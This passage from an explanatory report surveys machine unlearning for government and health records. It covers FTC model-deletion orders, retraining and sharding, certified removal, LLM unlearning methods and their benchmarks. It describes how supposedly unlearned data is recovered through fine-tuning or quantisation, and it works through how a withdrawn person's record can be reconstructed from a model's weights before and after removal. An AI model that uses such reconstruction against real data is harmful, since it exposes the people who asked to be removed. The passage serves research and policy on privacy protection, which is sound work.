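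A withdrawal is harder to audit when the agency may lawfully keep the original, because finding a copy does not by itself prove a breach, as it would if the agency had to delete everything. The inspector has to establish which copies exist, why each one is there and who has used it.

### Orders to delete the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further than most regulators. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook profiles, to destroy that data and any algorithms derived from it. The FTC has since used this remedy, often called algorithmic disgorgement, against several other companies.

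The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC's 2021 order required the company to delete those photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent, and any model developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data. Everalbum had mixed users' photos with images from public datasets, but the words "in part" meant it could not keep a model on the grounds that some of the training data was lawful.

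The FTC alleged that WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had collected data from children under 13 through its dieting app Kurbo without proper notice or parents' consent. Under a 2022 settlement, the company paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any algorithms built with them. In 2023 the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The order required the company to delete the images and any models derived from them, and banned it from using face recognition for security for five years. A 2024 order against the software company Avast, which had sold users' browsing histories, also required it to delete products and algorithms made from the data.

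Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid each had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies that had received the images or models to delete them, and to ask for written confirmation. Standard clauses let the FTC demand more documents and testimony later. The orders did not require an independent expert to search the companies' servers for copies, or to test whether a later model had learned from a deleted one. The threat of a perjury charge deters lying, but an executive can honestly swear that a model is gone without knowing that an engineer kept a copy.

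The FTC's powers cover businesses, so it could not make a tax agency or a health ministry delete a model. It might act against a contractor that misused government records. An order to delete an agency's own model would have to come from a court or, in Europe, a data protection regulator.

### Is deleting the whole model the only clear remedy?

Supporters of deleting the model argue that any lesser remedy leaves room for dispute. Nobody can locate one person's record in the weights, so an order to remove "the influence" of some data can lead to years of argument about how much remains. An order to delete a named file is easy to understand, and a company either obeys it or doesn't. Deleting the model also takes away what the company gained from the data. If a regulator orders only the data deleted, the developer can keep the model trained on them. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner,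 argued in 2021 that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from algorithms built with them.

The objection to deleting a model is that it punishes people who did nothing wrong. If a model is trained on the records of 57 million people, nearly all of them may be content for it to exist. If doctors rely on it, patients could lose a useful warning because of a dispute over someone else's data. Legal scholar Tiffany Li, who calls the trace that data leave in a model an "algorithmic shadow", has also warned that destroying models would hurt small companies most, since large ones can afford to train again.

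Whether deleting a model is proportionate depends largely on what share of the training data was unlawful and how much retraining costs. If an agency had no power to share any of the records, everything useful in the model came from the breach, so deletion is hard to call disproportionate. If one patient out of millions withdraws, it makes more sense to delete the training copy of her records now and leave them out of the next version. Training Foresight took little computing, so NHS England could delete it and train a replacement without much hardship. A company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would have a stronger objection to deleting it.

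Deletion can also be incomplete, because an order that covers one file leaves the model's derivatives in use unless it names them too. The FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" is broad enough to cover many derivatives, but that helps only if somebody knows they exist.

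## Can a model be retrained without the withdrawn records?

A developer can retrain a model without the withdrawn records if it still has everything the first run used and can tell which records to leave out. Nobody can remove a person's record from the weights of a trained model like Foresight, as ZME Science wrote, but NHS England could train a new Foresight without that record in about four days on the same computers. The larger difficulties are the number of people who might withdraw and the copies of the old model, which retraining does not change.

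### What retraining needs

Researchers judge every other method of removal against retraining from scratch. Training involves chance, because the weights start at random and the records arrive in random order, so the same data can produce many different models. Under the strict definition in *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019), a method unlearns Mei Lin's record only if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without her record would. Retraining meets this definition because the new run never uses the record. Faster methods that edit the finished weights mostly aim to approximate it.

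The definition is about how a developer made a model, which nobody can determine from the weights, so Mei Lin needs evidence about the training run itself. Two runs on identical data will normally end with different weights, so she can't conclude anything from a change in the weights after a withdrawal.

Retraining also needs the remaining data, which the developer may no longer have. Under the European Health Data Space, for example, a developer may keep an anonymous model for years after the access body has deleted the training records. If the developer later wanted to honour a withdrawal, it would have nothing to retrain on. The access body could extract the data again, but hospitals would have corrected, merged and deleted some records in the meantime.

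The developer needs the original code and settings too, including the steps that prepared the data. Comet's developers, for example, converted each test result to a rank in tenths. If Mei Lin's blood sugar result was used to set the boundaries between the tenths and the developer reuses those boundaries, the new model still depends on her test, though only very slightly because she is one patient among millions. Strict retraining would recalculate the boundaries without her result.

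Finally, retraining requires computers where the data are held. Ellershaw and colleagues say that getting large-scale computing and health records in one place had been a bottleneck, and that Foresight needed a cluster of graphics processors inside NHS England's environment, the first one there. If an agency dismantles its cluster when a project ends, it can't retrain the model, even if the run would be short.

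### Finding the person in the training data

To retrain a model without someone's records, the developer needs an index that links the person to their training examples. The NHS has a good index for its ordinary data releases, which records each opt-out against the patient's NHS number, according to *National Data Opt-Out*. The UK Health Security Agency checks patients against a central list of those numbers before releasing data, according to its *Approval standards and guidelines*. When NHS Digital applies an opt-out, it removes the patient's full record and tells the recipient how many records and patients it removed.

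All of this happens while the data still carry NHS numbers. After de-identification, whether a person's records can still be removed depends on what the agency kept. Barts Health, a London hospital group, distinguishes pseudonymised data, where a code replaces the patient's details and the hospital keeps the link between them, from anonymised data, where the patient can't be identified.

If the agency keeps the link, it can find Mei Lin's records when she withdraws, but a thief or a curious employee could use the same link to identify everyone in the dataset. Destroying the link removes that danger, but the agency then loses the ability to do what she asks. Her former husband could still pick out her patient records in minutes from the dates he knows, even though the agency might be unable to find them.

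Mei Lin could describe her own record, as the ICO suggests people do when an organisation holds no names. This works best for unusual histories, which are also the ones a model is most likely to memorise. Her diabetes and heart failure might match 40 patients' records, including her own. The developer could leave out all 40 without harming a national model, although the other 39 patients didn't ask for their records to be withdrawn.

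It is better for the agency to keep the link between names and codes and for the developer to hold only the codes. When someone withdraws, the agency looks up their code and sends it to the developer, who never learns the name. Foresight's data had pseudonyms in place of NHS numbers, so this should be possible if NHS England kept a way to match them. The developer still needs its own list of which codes went into which training run, because it may have split a long history into several training sequences or trained several versions of the model on different patients. Even a perfect index of patients would miss information about one patient in another's record, such as a note about Mei Lin's diabetes in her daughter's file.

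### Splitting the data to retrain less

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) so that a withdrawal would not mean repeating the whole run. For patients' records, it would work like this:

1. Divide the patients at random into S equal groups, called shards, keeping each patient's records together.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
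3. Within each shard, add the data in slices. Train on the first slice and save the weights, then add the second slice, train on both and save again, and continue to the last.
4. To make a forecast, run all the models and take a majority vote or average their probabilities.
5. When a patient withdraws, delete her records, go back to the weights saved just before her slice came in, and train that one model forward again.

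The other models never used her records, so they can stay as they are. This is still exact unlearning, but it takes a fraction of the computation. Most of the saving comes from the shards. Slicing reduces the average retraining by at most a third, because each stage of training also repeats the earlier slices. Slicing doesn't help with decision trees, which a developer has to rebuild from the start whenever the data change.

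SISA also creates more files to delete. With 20 shards and 50 slices per shard, the developer saves up to 1,000 sets of weights. Mei Lin's record influences every set that the developer saved for her shard after adding her slice.

The guarantee also holds only if people's requests do not depend on the published model, as *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out. Suppose patients withdraw because the model's forecasts about them are uncomfortably accurate. Those forecasts depend partly on how the developer divided the data into shards, so after the withdrawals the remaining patients are no longer divided randomly, whereas a fresh run would divide them randomly. Requests prompted by a newspaper story about the project would not cause this problem. Retraining everything with a new random division avoids it.

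### Twenty shards against a national opt-out

With 20 shards, one withdrawal means retraining 5% of the system. For several withdrawals handled together, the chance that a particular shard escapes one of them is 1 − 1/S, and the chance that it escapes all k is that number multiplied by itself k times. The expected share of shards to retrain is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ

For S = 20, this gives 5% for one withdrawal, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100. In Bourtoule and colleagues' experiments, the advantage over full retraining disappeared above about three requests per shard, which would be 60 requests here.

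They considered that sufficient because, in the research they cite, people asked for about one deletion per million records. English patients opt out of data sharing far more often. On 31 May 2026, 5.62% had opted out, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. The NHS page lists 3,619,104 people for November 2024. The opt-out covers sharing data for research and planning, not removal from a trained model, and it didn't apply to Foresight. It is still the best guide to how many people might withdraw if they could. Demand may be higher, since 27% of the adults in Understanding Patient Data's UK survey believed they had already opted out.

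Opt-outs also come in bursts. Kelly, citing *The Observer* in *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out*, reports that nearly 1.3 million people opted out in June 2021, during a dispute over a plan to collect GP records. In a letter of August 2026, a health minister gave a rise of about 60,000 over four months and expressed concern about mistrust of Palantir, the American company associated with the NHS's national data platform. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, calculates that this rise is only about 0.1% of England's population.

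Sixty thousand withdrawals in four months is a small share of the population, but it is about 500 a day, and 500 random withdrawals would almost certainly hit all 20 SISA shards. To limit each day's retraining to half the system, Foresight would need about 720 shards of some 79,000 patients each. Covering rare diseases was one of the main reasons for training on the whole country, but a disease that affects one person in 100,000 would average less than one patient per shard. About 45% of the 720 models would never have trained on a case, and most of the others would have trained on only one.

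Bourtoule and colleagues suggest putting people who are likely to withdraw in the same few shards, so that the other shards seldom need retraining. They also warn that this could make predictions less fair. In Understanding Patient Data's survey, respondents from ethnic minority backgrounds were more likely to report having opted out, so NHS England might end up concentrating them in the shards that lose the most data. People's reports of having opted out are also unreliable, which is another reason not to sort patients by them.

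For Foresight, collecting a month's withdrawal requests and then retraining the whole model would be simpler. That would occupy eight processors for about four days a month. SISA makes more sense for a model that is expensive to train and has few withdrawals. A large model trained on tax records might be such a model, since taxpayers have no general right to withdraw their returns and records might be removed only after errors or successful complaints.

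Retraining without everyone who has opted out would remove about 3.2 million of Foresight's 57 million patients. medConfidential's *GPDOO numbers* (2026) argues that opt-outs have no material effect on research, because researchers who predicted serious damage have not published evidence of it. The lack of published evidence is weak support, and medConfidential campaigns for opt-outs. Still, losing 6% of patients would probably have little effect on forecasts for common diseases. For the disease with 570 patients, about 32 would be removed if they opted out at the average rate.

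### How much accuracy sharding costs

Each model in SISA learns from less data, so it may predict less accurately than one model trained on everything. Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on simple tasks with 20 shards and 50 slices. It processed eight withdrawals from a dataset of shopping records 4.6 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 from a set of house-number photographs 2.5 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. With more than 20 shards, accuracy fell by more than five points, even on tasks like these.

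Results were much worse on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Processing 39 withdrawals was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and the share of photographs whose correct category was among the system's top five guesses fell by about 19 percentage points. The researchers attributed this drop to each shard having too few examples of each category. Foresight predicts the next of 40,000 kinds of medical event, which is more like this task than the one with shopping records, so a sharded Foresight would probably lose a good deal of accuracy.

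Starting from a model already trained on public data reduces the loss of accuracy. When the researchers did this with another set of photographs and ten shards, accuracy fell by about four points. An agency could similarly fine-tune a separate copy of a public language model, or a small add-on to it, on each shard of its case files. The public model would not need to change when records were withdrawn from the agency's files.

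### A separate module for each source

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made it practical to remove a whole dataset from a large language model. *FlexOlmo* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a model made of separate parts called experts. Each data owner trains an expert on its own records without sharing them, and the developer combines these experts with one trained on public data. An owner can later have its expert removed without further training. The researchers tested versions with up to 37 billion weights on 31 tasks. Adding the owners' experts improved performance by an average of 41% over the public expert alone, so the model still benefited from the owners' data even though the experts were trained separately.

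If separate experts had been trained on the Taiwanese and American health records, Taiwan could withdraw its data and the developer could drop the expert trained on it. Removing one Taiwanese patient's records would still require retraining that expert without them.

Separate modules for individual people are much harder. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, argue that a separate module for each source makes the model grow with every source and stops it learning from them jointly. They instead let sources share neurons, the units whose outputs the weights combine. In each layer of a one-billion-weight model, 500 neurons were active for every text. The model also had a pool of 8,000 others, of which each Wikipedia article used a fixed random set of 100. The model tended to store details found in only one article in that article's set, and knowledge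 common to many articles in the shared neurons.

The model trained on about six million articles, and the researchers could switch off any one of them. When they did, the model mostly lost the facts that only that article contained and kept those that other articles also covered. Its results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article, and its general performance matched that of an ordinary model.

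Six million sources is an impressive, national scale, but this isn't exact unlearning, because the 500 shared neurons were trained on every article, including the ones later switched off. Switching an article off also leaves its weights in the file. The researchers can erase them permanently by setting the article's 100 neurons to zero, but each neuron in the pool serves about 75,000 articles. Because the sets are random, permanently erasing 55 articles would wipe out about half the pool. Millions of patients could each have a switch, but erasing the neurons of more than a few would degrade the model's information about other patients. The developer would also have to label every record with its owner during training, which again requires an index.

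Add-ons don't yet solve the problem of handling large numbers of removal requests either. *MLUBench* (2026), which tests repeated removals from models that process both text and images, describes a method that trains small adapters to deal with these requests. The paper calls handling a million requests "still an open problem".

### Copies that retraining does not reach

Retraining replaces one set of weights but doesn't change anything people made from the old set. Bourtoule and colleagues encountered a small example of this when they considered training a controller to decide which shard's model to trust for each prediction. The controller improved accuracy only modestly, and it would have needed retraining whenever someone withdrew data used to train it.

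Suppose a national agency retrains its model without Mei Lin's record, but a hospital has already fine-tuned a copy of the old model on its own patients' data. The hospital's copy started from weights that her record had influenced. To remove that influence, the hospital has to repeat its fine-tuning on the new model. Moving its existing low-rank add-on to the new model would not be enough, because the hospital trained the add-on to correct the old model's errors.

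A smaller model trained to imitate the large model's forecasts is easier to overlook, because its developer may never have handled a patient's record. Synthetic data can spread the records' influence even further. *Zero-shot Medical Event Prediction Using a Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2025) describes earlier work in which a model trained on 3.7 million people's medical histories generated artificial ones. On five prediction tasks, the artificial records did as well as real ones or better. Data this useful will spread, and a researcher who trains a model on them may not know whose records were used to generate them.

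An agency may delete the old weights and the training file, then accidentally restore both from a backup when a disk fails. It needs to either delete the backups too or keep a list of withdrawn files and check it after every restoration.

How far a withdrawal should reach depends on whose records are withdrawn and why. A logistic regression fitted to synthetic data probably contains almost nothing about any one of 3.7 million people, so rebuilding it because one patient withdrew would achieve very little. The case for deleting the model would be much stronger if an agency had shared the entire dataset unlawfully.

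Nobody can reliably recall weights after releasing them to the public. Meta could publish a new version of Llama without a particular book, but people who had downloaded the old version could keep using it. The same limit applies to modular designs. A data owner can have its expert removed from a service the developer runs, but anyone who has already downloaded the expert can keep running it.

A model is much easier to withdraw if it has been kept inside a secure environment. NHS England has kept Foresight inside its own, so it should be able to list every trained version, checkpoint and backup, and delete or replace those that used a withdrawn record. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* describes a staff check on forecasts and summary results before they leave the environment, and NHS England could not recall any that had already left.

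Expanding the project could end that advantage. NHS England plans to test Foresight in other nations. Its staff could bring foreign records into the environment for the test or send the weights abroad, as the Delphi-2M researchers did when they took their model to Denmark. If NHS England sent the weights, a patient's withdrawal in England would depend on a foreign institution deleting its copy and everything it had made from that copy.

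## Do faster unlearning methods remove records or hide them?

For simple models such as logistic regressions, a developer can remove one person's record with a single calculation and prove that almost nothing of it remains. Nobody has a practical method with a comparable proof for large neural networks. The methods developers use on these networks mostly make withdrawn material less likely to appear in the output. Much of the material often stays in the weights, and researchers have recovered it by training the model a little further or by compressing the model.

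### A proof for simple models

Approximate unlearning edits a trained model to resemble one trained without the withdrawn records. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) shows how to do this with a guarantee for linear models, such as the logistic regression that scored the café owner's tax return.

The loss of such a model is convex, which means that it has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point. Training ends at that point, where the slopes that all the records contribute cancel out. Taking away Mei Lin's record upsets the balance, so the lowest point moves. The developer can estimate its new position from the slope that her record contributed and the curvature of the loss on everyone else's records:

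new weights = old weights + (slope from her record ÷ curvature from the others)

Real models have many weights, so the curvature is a matrix, a table with a row and a column for each weight. Instead of dividing by the curvature, the developer multiplies by the matrix's inverse.

A toy model with one weight shows why this works. The model predicts the same amount for every benefit claim. Trained on claims of £100, £200 and £600 to minimise the squared error, it predicts their average, £300. To withdraw the £600 claim, the developer first calculates the slope of that claim's squared error at the current prediction, 2 × (300 − 600) = −600. The squared errors of the other two claims each have a curvature of 2, for a total of 4. Dividing the slope by this total and adding the result to the old weight gives 300 − 600/4 = £150, exactly the average of the two remaining claims.

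The step is exact here because squared error has the same curvature everywhere. In logistic regression the curvature changes as the weights move, so the step is slightly inaccurate, and even a tiny error can reveal the withdrawn record. If only one taxpayer in the data earned royalties from a hymn book, a model trained without that return would normally have a weight of exactly zero for hymn-book royalties. A weight of 0.001 after the removal would show that the training data had included such a return.

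Guo and colleagues hide the error in noise. Before training, the developer adds a random term to the loss, which shifts all the weights a little. The developer chooses enough noise that, for any set T of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(edited model is in T) / P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε

The two probabilities differ by at most about 10% at ε = 0.1 and by at most a factor of about 2.7 at ε = 1. The researchers mostly used ε = 1 and allowed a very small probability that the guarantee would fail.

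Each removal leaves some error, so a given amount of noise covers only a limited number of removals before the developer has to retrain. In a test on a million photographs of scenes, Guo and colleagues added enough noise for more than 10,000 removals, which lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. One removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. The developer has to retrain sooner if the removed records are unusual. In a model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, the oddly shaped digits had the largest effect on the weights and were the hardest to remove.

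Agencies that score tax returns or benefit claims with logistic regression could use this method, though it doesn't cover decision trees. They would have to plan for it, because the noise is added before training. An agency that can refit its model in two minutes might decide to do that instead. The method is more useful for least-squares regression, where the step is exact and needs no noise. The curvature table is a summary that the agency can keep after deleting the training data, so it could later remove Mei Lin using only the table and her own record.

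### Why the proof does not cover deep networks

The loss of a deep network has many low points, and which one training reaches depends on the random starting weights and the order of the records. Without Mei Lin's record, training might have ended at a different low point, and the curvature around the present one gives no information about that. The calculation would also be enormous, because the curvature table for Foresight's 243 million weights would have about 59 quadrillion entries.

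One compromise is to freeze an existing network trained on public data and train only a final linear layer on the agency's records. The guarantee then applies to that layer. If the agency also trained the earlier layers on its records, correcting the final layer is not enough because, as *PUMA* (2022) points out, the earlier layers learned their representations partly from the withdrawn data.

Theorists have made some progress since. *Descend or Rewind?* (2025) proves guarantees for two methods that work with ordinary training in small random batches, and it aims to cover non-convex losses. One method continues training from the final weights on the remaining data. The other first returns to an earlier checkpoint, so it partly retrains the model. But according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, most theory still concerns convex losses and models with few weights,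 and researchers still poorly understand whether most unlearning methods can be certified at all. The strongest guarantees therefore apply mainly to models that an agency could retrain cheaply anyway.

### How developers edit a large model

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse. The program computes the slope of the loss on the withdrawn text and moves the weights up it, so that the model predicts the text worse. Since the loss can rise without limit, this soon damages everything else the model can do. The developer therefore usually adds a second term that keeps the loss low on a sample of the remaining data:

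total loss = −(loss on withdrawn data) + α × (loss on remaining data)

A larger α protects the model's general ability but weakens the removal. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which gradient ascent alone made a model almost useless, while adding a protective term limited the loss to 18% of its performance.

Negative preference optimisation adapts a technique for training chatbots on which of two answers people prefer. It treats the withdrawn text as a rejected answer and makes it less probable than it was in the original model. As the probability falls, each training step changes the model less, so this method damages the model less than plain gradient ascent does.

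Representation misdirection instead trains the model to produce scrambled signals in some of its middle layers when it reads withdrawn material, while leaving its signals for other material unchanged. The model then tends to answer questions on the withdrawn subject badly.

All three methods normally need the withdrawn data, so an agency must keep Mei Lin's record until the developer has finished unlearning it. European law permits this temporary retention, according to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026). The paper introduces a method that uses only the remaining data and some information saved during training, which would let the agency delete her record as soon as she asked.

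These methods can also overshoot the target, which is the forecast a retrained model would give. In the earlier example, models trained with Mei Lin's record gave her a 12% probability of heart failure, and models trained without it gave 5%. Gradient ascent might push the figure down to 0.1%. Anyone who compared that with the forecasts for similar patients could guess that she had withdrawn her record, and a doctor who used the model might miss a real risk.

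### What the benchmarks measure

TOFU, a widely used test, starts with a model fine-tuned on questions and answers about invented authors. The developer has to make the model forget some of them, and the tester compares the resulting model with one fine-tuned without those authors. For each question, the tester calculates the probability each model assigns to the right answer relative to wrong ones, then checks statistically whether the two models' results differ.

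MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. It measures whether the edited model can still continue the withdrawn text word for word, whether it can answer questions about it, and whether a membership inference attack still detects the text. It also tests how well the model does on material it should have kept, which in the Harry Potter test is pages from a fan wiki.

The retrained model is essential to both tests, but researchers often leave it out. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the misuse of the term "machine unlearning", notes that several later studies used TOFU without the retrained model and counted any failure to give the right answer as forgetting. Even MUSE judges two of its measures only by how low the scores are. A model retrained without the novels would still know much of the plot from the fan wiki, so a model that knows nothing about Harry Potter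 doesn't match it. A model that refuses every question would get an excellent forgetting score while its weights still contained the books.

### Getting the data back

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates hidden facts from missing ones. In one version they used the years of major twentieth-century events, such as the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948:

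1. They divided the facts at random into five groups of 157.
2. They applied an unlearning method to all five groups, using a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights.
3. They trained the edited model again on four of the groups.
4. They tested it on the fifth.

Knowing when one event happened barely helps in guessing the year of another, so if the model now does well on the fifth group, the facts must still have been in its weights. The new training only made them accessible again. Deeb and Roger tested gradient ascent, representation misdirection and training on wrong answers. For facts learned in the original training, the edited models recovered at least 88% of the unedited model's accuracy.

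The method matters more than the figure, because many other recovery tests retrain the model on the withdrawn facts themselves. This makes it hard to tell what the model still contained from what it has just relearned.

Deeb and Roger also tested unlearning on the birthdays of invented people, which they had taught the model by fine-tuning. They concluded that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts from the original training. TOFU is one such test. This suggests that agencies may find records used only in fine-tuning easier to remove than records used to train a model from scratch.

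Zhang and colleagues recovered withdrawn material without any training by quantising the models, which means rounding each weight to one of a few values to save memory. They tested six versions of gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation on MUSE. With the methods that protect general ability, the models kept 21% of the withdrawn knowledge on average before quantisation and 83% after rounding to 4 bits per weight. One model's figure on the Harry Potter test rose from 13% to about 89%.

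The explanation lies in how little unlearning changes the weights. The rounding rule is

rounded weight = Δ × round(weight / Δ), where Δ = largest weight / 2^(N−1)

and N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 1, rounding to 4 bits gives steps of 0.125. A weight of 0.51 becomes 0.5. If unlearning had moved it to 0.53, it would still become 0.5, and the change would disappear. At 8 bits the steps are only 0.008, so the change would survive. Developers keep the changes small to protect the rest of the model. The unlearning tests that Zhang and colleagues list used step sizes of at most 0.00001, while Meta used up to 0.0003 to train the same size of Llama 3.

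This can happen without an attack. A hospital might compress a national model to run it on its own computer and unknowingly bring back records that the agency believed it had removed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger unlearning steps, applied only to the parts of the model most involved with the withdrawn data, reduced the problem, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

### Has unlearning improved since 2024?

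Unlearning methods have improved, but the best published results still fall short of retraining. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge that representation misdirection had suppressed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can accidentally undo unlearning.

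Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that unlearning can fail even with a well-chosen training objective. They trained a model to imitate the outputs of another that had never seen the unwanted material, which ought to be ideal unlearning, but a few steps of fine-tuning reversed it. The imitation had changed the model's outputs without removing the underlying capability. A follow-up post, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, explains that a network spreads a capability across its weights in whatever way helped prediction, so removing it means rebuilding much of that structure, which is likely to take substantial compute.

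Their remedy was to start from weights that contain less to recover. They trained a new network with random weights to imitate an unlearned model, and it learned the wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones. To save computation, they also tried adding noise to a copy of the unlearned model and training that instead, which also made the unlearning harder to reverse. The tests concerned abilities, such as answering questions about dangerous weapons. A person's record is harder to remove, because the new network can learn any small trace of it that remains in the unlearned model's outputs.

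Other researchers look for weights that can change slightly without bringing the data back. According to the survey, negative preference optimisation tends to leave a model at a sharp low point of the loss, where a small change to the weights is enough to reverse the unlearning. Training for a flat low point makes the unlearning harder to reverse.

*BLADE* (2026) illustrates that a high benchmark score does not establish removal. On a version of TOFU, its method scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, compared with 0.83 for the next best method and 0.59 for gradient ascent. It still performed worse after one further training pass over the withdrawn questions. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models edited with its method relearn withdrawn answers more slowly than models edited by gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation,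 but faster than a retrained model. Comparing relearning speed with a retrained model's is a better test, because even a model that had never seen the answers would learn them eventually.

### Removing a subject or one person's record

Most of these experiments concern facts or skills that appear in many training documents, but Mei Lin's record appears in only one. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate names for two tasks. Untraining reverses the effect of particular examples, so the target is a model trained on everything else. Unlearning removes a whole concept or behaviour, including what the model learned about it from examples nobody has listed. A person who asks for her data to be deleted is asking for untraining.

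Removing a topic from a model and untraining one person's record can require very different changes. A health service that wanted its model to know nothing about heart failure would have to change the model drastically. To untrain Mei Lin's record, it should change the model very little if the model has not memorised anything specific to her, because a model trained without her record would make nearly the same forecasts. There is more to remove for a patient with a rare history, which a model is more likely to memorise.

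The 88% recovery rate shows that a model can stop producing material without losing it, though it doesn't mean that 88% of Mei Lin's record would survive. An agency should therefore be cautious about similar claims for records. The argument for doing nothing also fails for large groups, such as all the patients of one hospital, because their records together may have changed the model a good deal.

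Research on individual records also gives reasons for caution. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) warns that weak tests can give people a false sense of privacy. Developers often can't precisely control how completely an approximate method removes a given record, according to *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025). *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025) describes traces that don't show in the edited model's outputs, and proposes a method that comes close to retraining in the paper's tests. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) found that unlearning some people's records increased the privacy risk for some people whose records stayed in the data.

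### How a withdrawal can expose the person

Even removing a record perfectly can reveal information about it. Anyone who has the model from before and after the withdrawal can compare the two, and the difference depends on the withdrawn record. In 2021 Chen and colleagues used such comparisons to infer whether a record had been in the training data, an attack called membership inference. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Bertran, Tang and colleagues reconstructed the record itself.

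Linear regression shows why this is possible. Write each person's record as a list of numbers x, with an outcome y, and let β be the model's weights, so that the prediction is x·β. Let C be the curvature table, which in linear regression depends only on how the entries in people's records vary together (up to a constant factor). Ignoring any penalty on large weights, the weights β⁺ that training reaches with everyone's records satisfy

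Cβ⁺ = sum of x times y over everyone

Taking out one person removes her contribution from both sides, so the new weights β⁻ satisfy

Cβ⁻ − x(x·β⁻) = the same sum − xy

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = x × (y − x·β⁻)

The bracket on the right is a single number, the new model's error in predicting her outcome. The change in the weights, multiplied by C, is therefore her record multiplied by one unknown number. Models normally include a constant entry that equals 1 for everyone, so that entry of the result equals the unknown number. If the result is 0.02, 0.06 and 0.84, and the first entry is the constant, the attacker divides by 0.02 and gets 1, 3 and 42. The 3 might be her number of children and the 42 the number of weeks she claimed benefits.

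The attacker doesn't know C exactly, since it comes from the private data, but can estimate it from a public sample of similar people. Bertran and colleagues tested this on income data from a 2018 American census survey in three states. When they removed one person, retrained the model fully and compared the weights, they could reconstruct that person's record almost perfectly. Before any deletion, the likelihood-ratio attack had done little better than guessing on models trained on the same data. Bertran's team also reconstructed many records from logistic regressions, though less exactly.

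A benefits agency could give attackers everything they need if, for the sake of openness, it published its scoring formula and a corrected version after each withdrawal. Certified removal does not prevent this, because its guarantee covers only how the edited model differs from a retrained one, and both differ from the old model. The correction also makes the attack easier, because it adds the slope from Mei Lin's record divided by the curvature, and multiplying that change by the curvature recovers the slope.

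Processing requests in batches would help. If 50 people withdraw at once, the same calculation gives a mixture of 50 records, which is much harder to separate. Keeping the old and new weights private also helps, but copies of the old model may already be outside the agency. Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the weights.

### Is partial removal worth having?

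Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, argue that no single technique can do everything people expect of unlearning. Suppressing a model's outputs leaves the data's influence in place, and a model can still make similar predictions after the data is removed.

They add that restricting a model's outputs can't control how people use them, and that targeted changes often affect material they weren't meant to change. Suppression can also require keeping the information a person wants removed. A filter that blocks statements about Mei Lin's diabetes needs some record of who she is and what to block.

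The researchers also doubt that technical methods will improve much soon. That looks a little too pessimistic given recent work on resisting recovery, but their main argument would hold even if a removal method worked perfectly.

Defenders of partial removal reply that the danger is often exposure, so what the weights contain matters much less if nobody can get private data out of the system. Yoon and colleagues accept this when the only goal is to control outputs, but not when somebody is entitled to have the data's influence removed. Courts have sometimes accepted suppression. In a 2019 ruling that Bogen and colleagues discuss, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from its search results in EU countries, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

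Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, are more hopeful. They think unlearning could help developers comply with the EU's AI Act if researchers solve the open technical problems and policymakers clear up the legal ambiguities. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis. Bogen and colleagues also see value in imperfect methods, and suggest that regulators could expect reasonable best efforts and not seek massive fines if a model's outputs still resembled the removed data.

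For government records, whether suppression is enough should depend on why the data must go. If a chatbot has been revealing patients' addresses, suppression can protect people at once while the developer prepares a retrained model, provided the agency controls all access to the weights. It would do much less for Foresight, where access controls already keep the public away from the outputs. If the agency had no right to use the records, suppression doesn't address the complaint, because the agency would keep the benefit of training on them. In either case, the agency should tell people whether it has removed the records or only suppressed them, because a patient who hears that her record has been "unlearned" will reasonably believe that it is gone.

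## Can an auditor tell from the model alone that records are gone?

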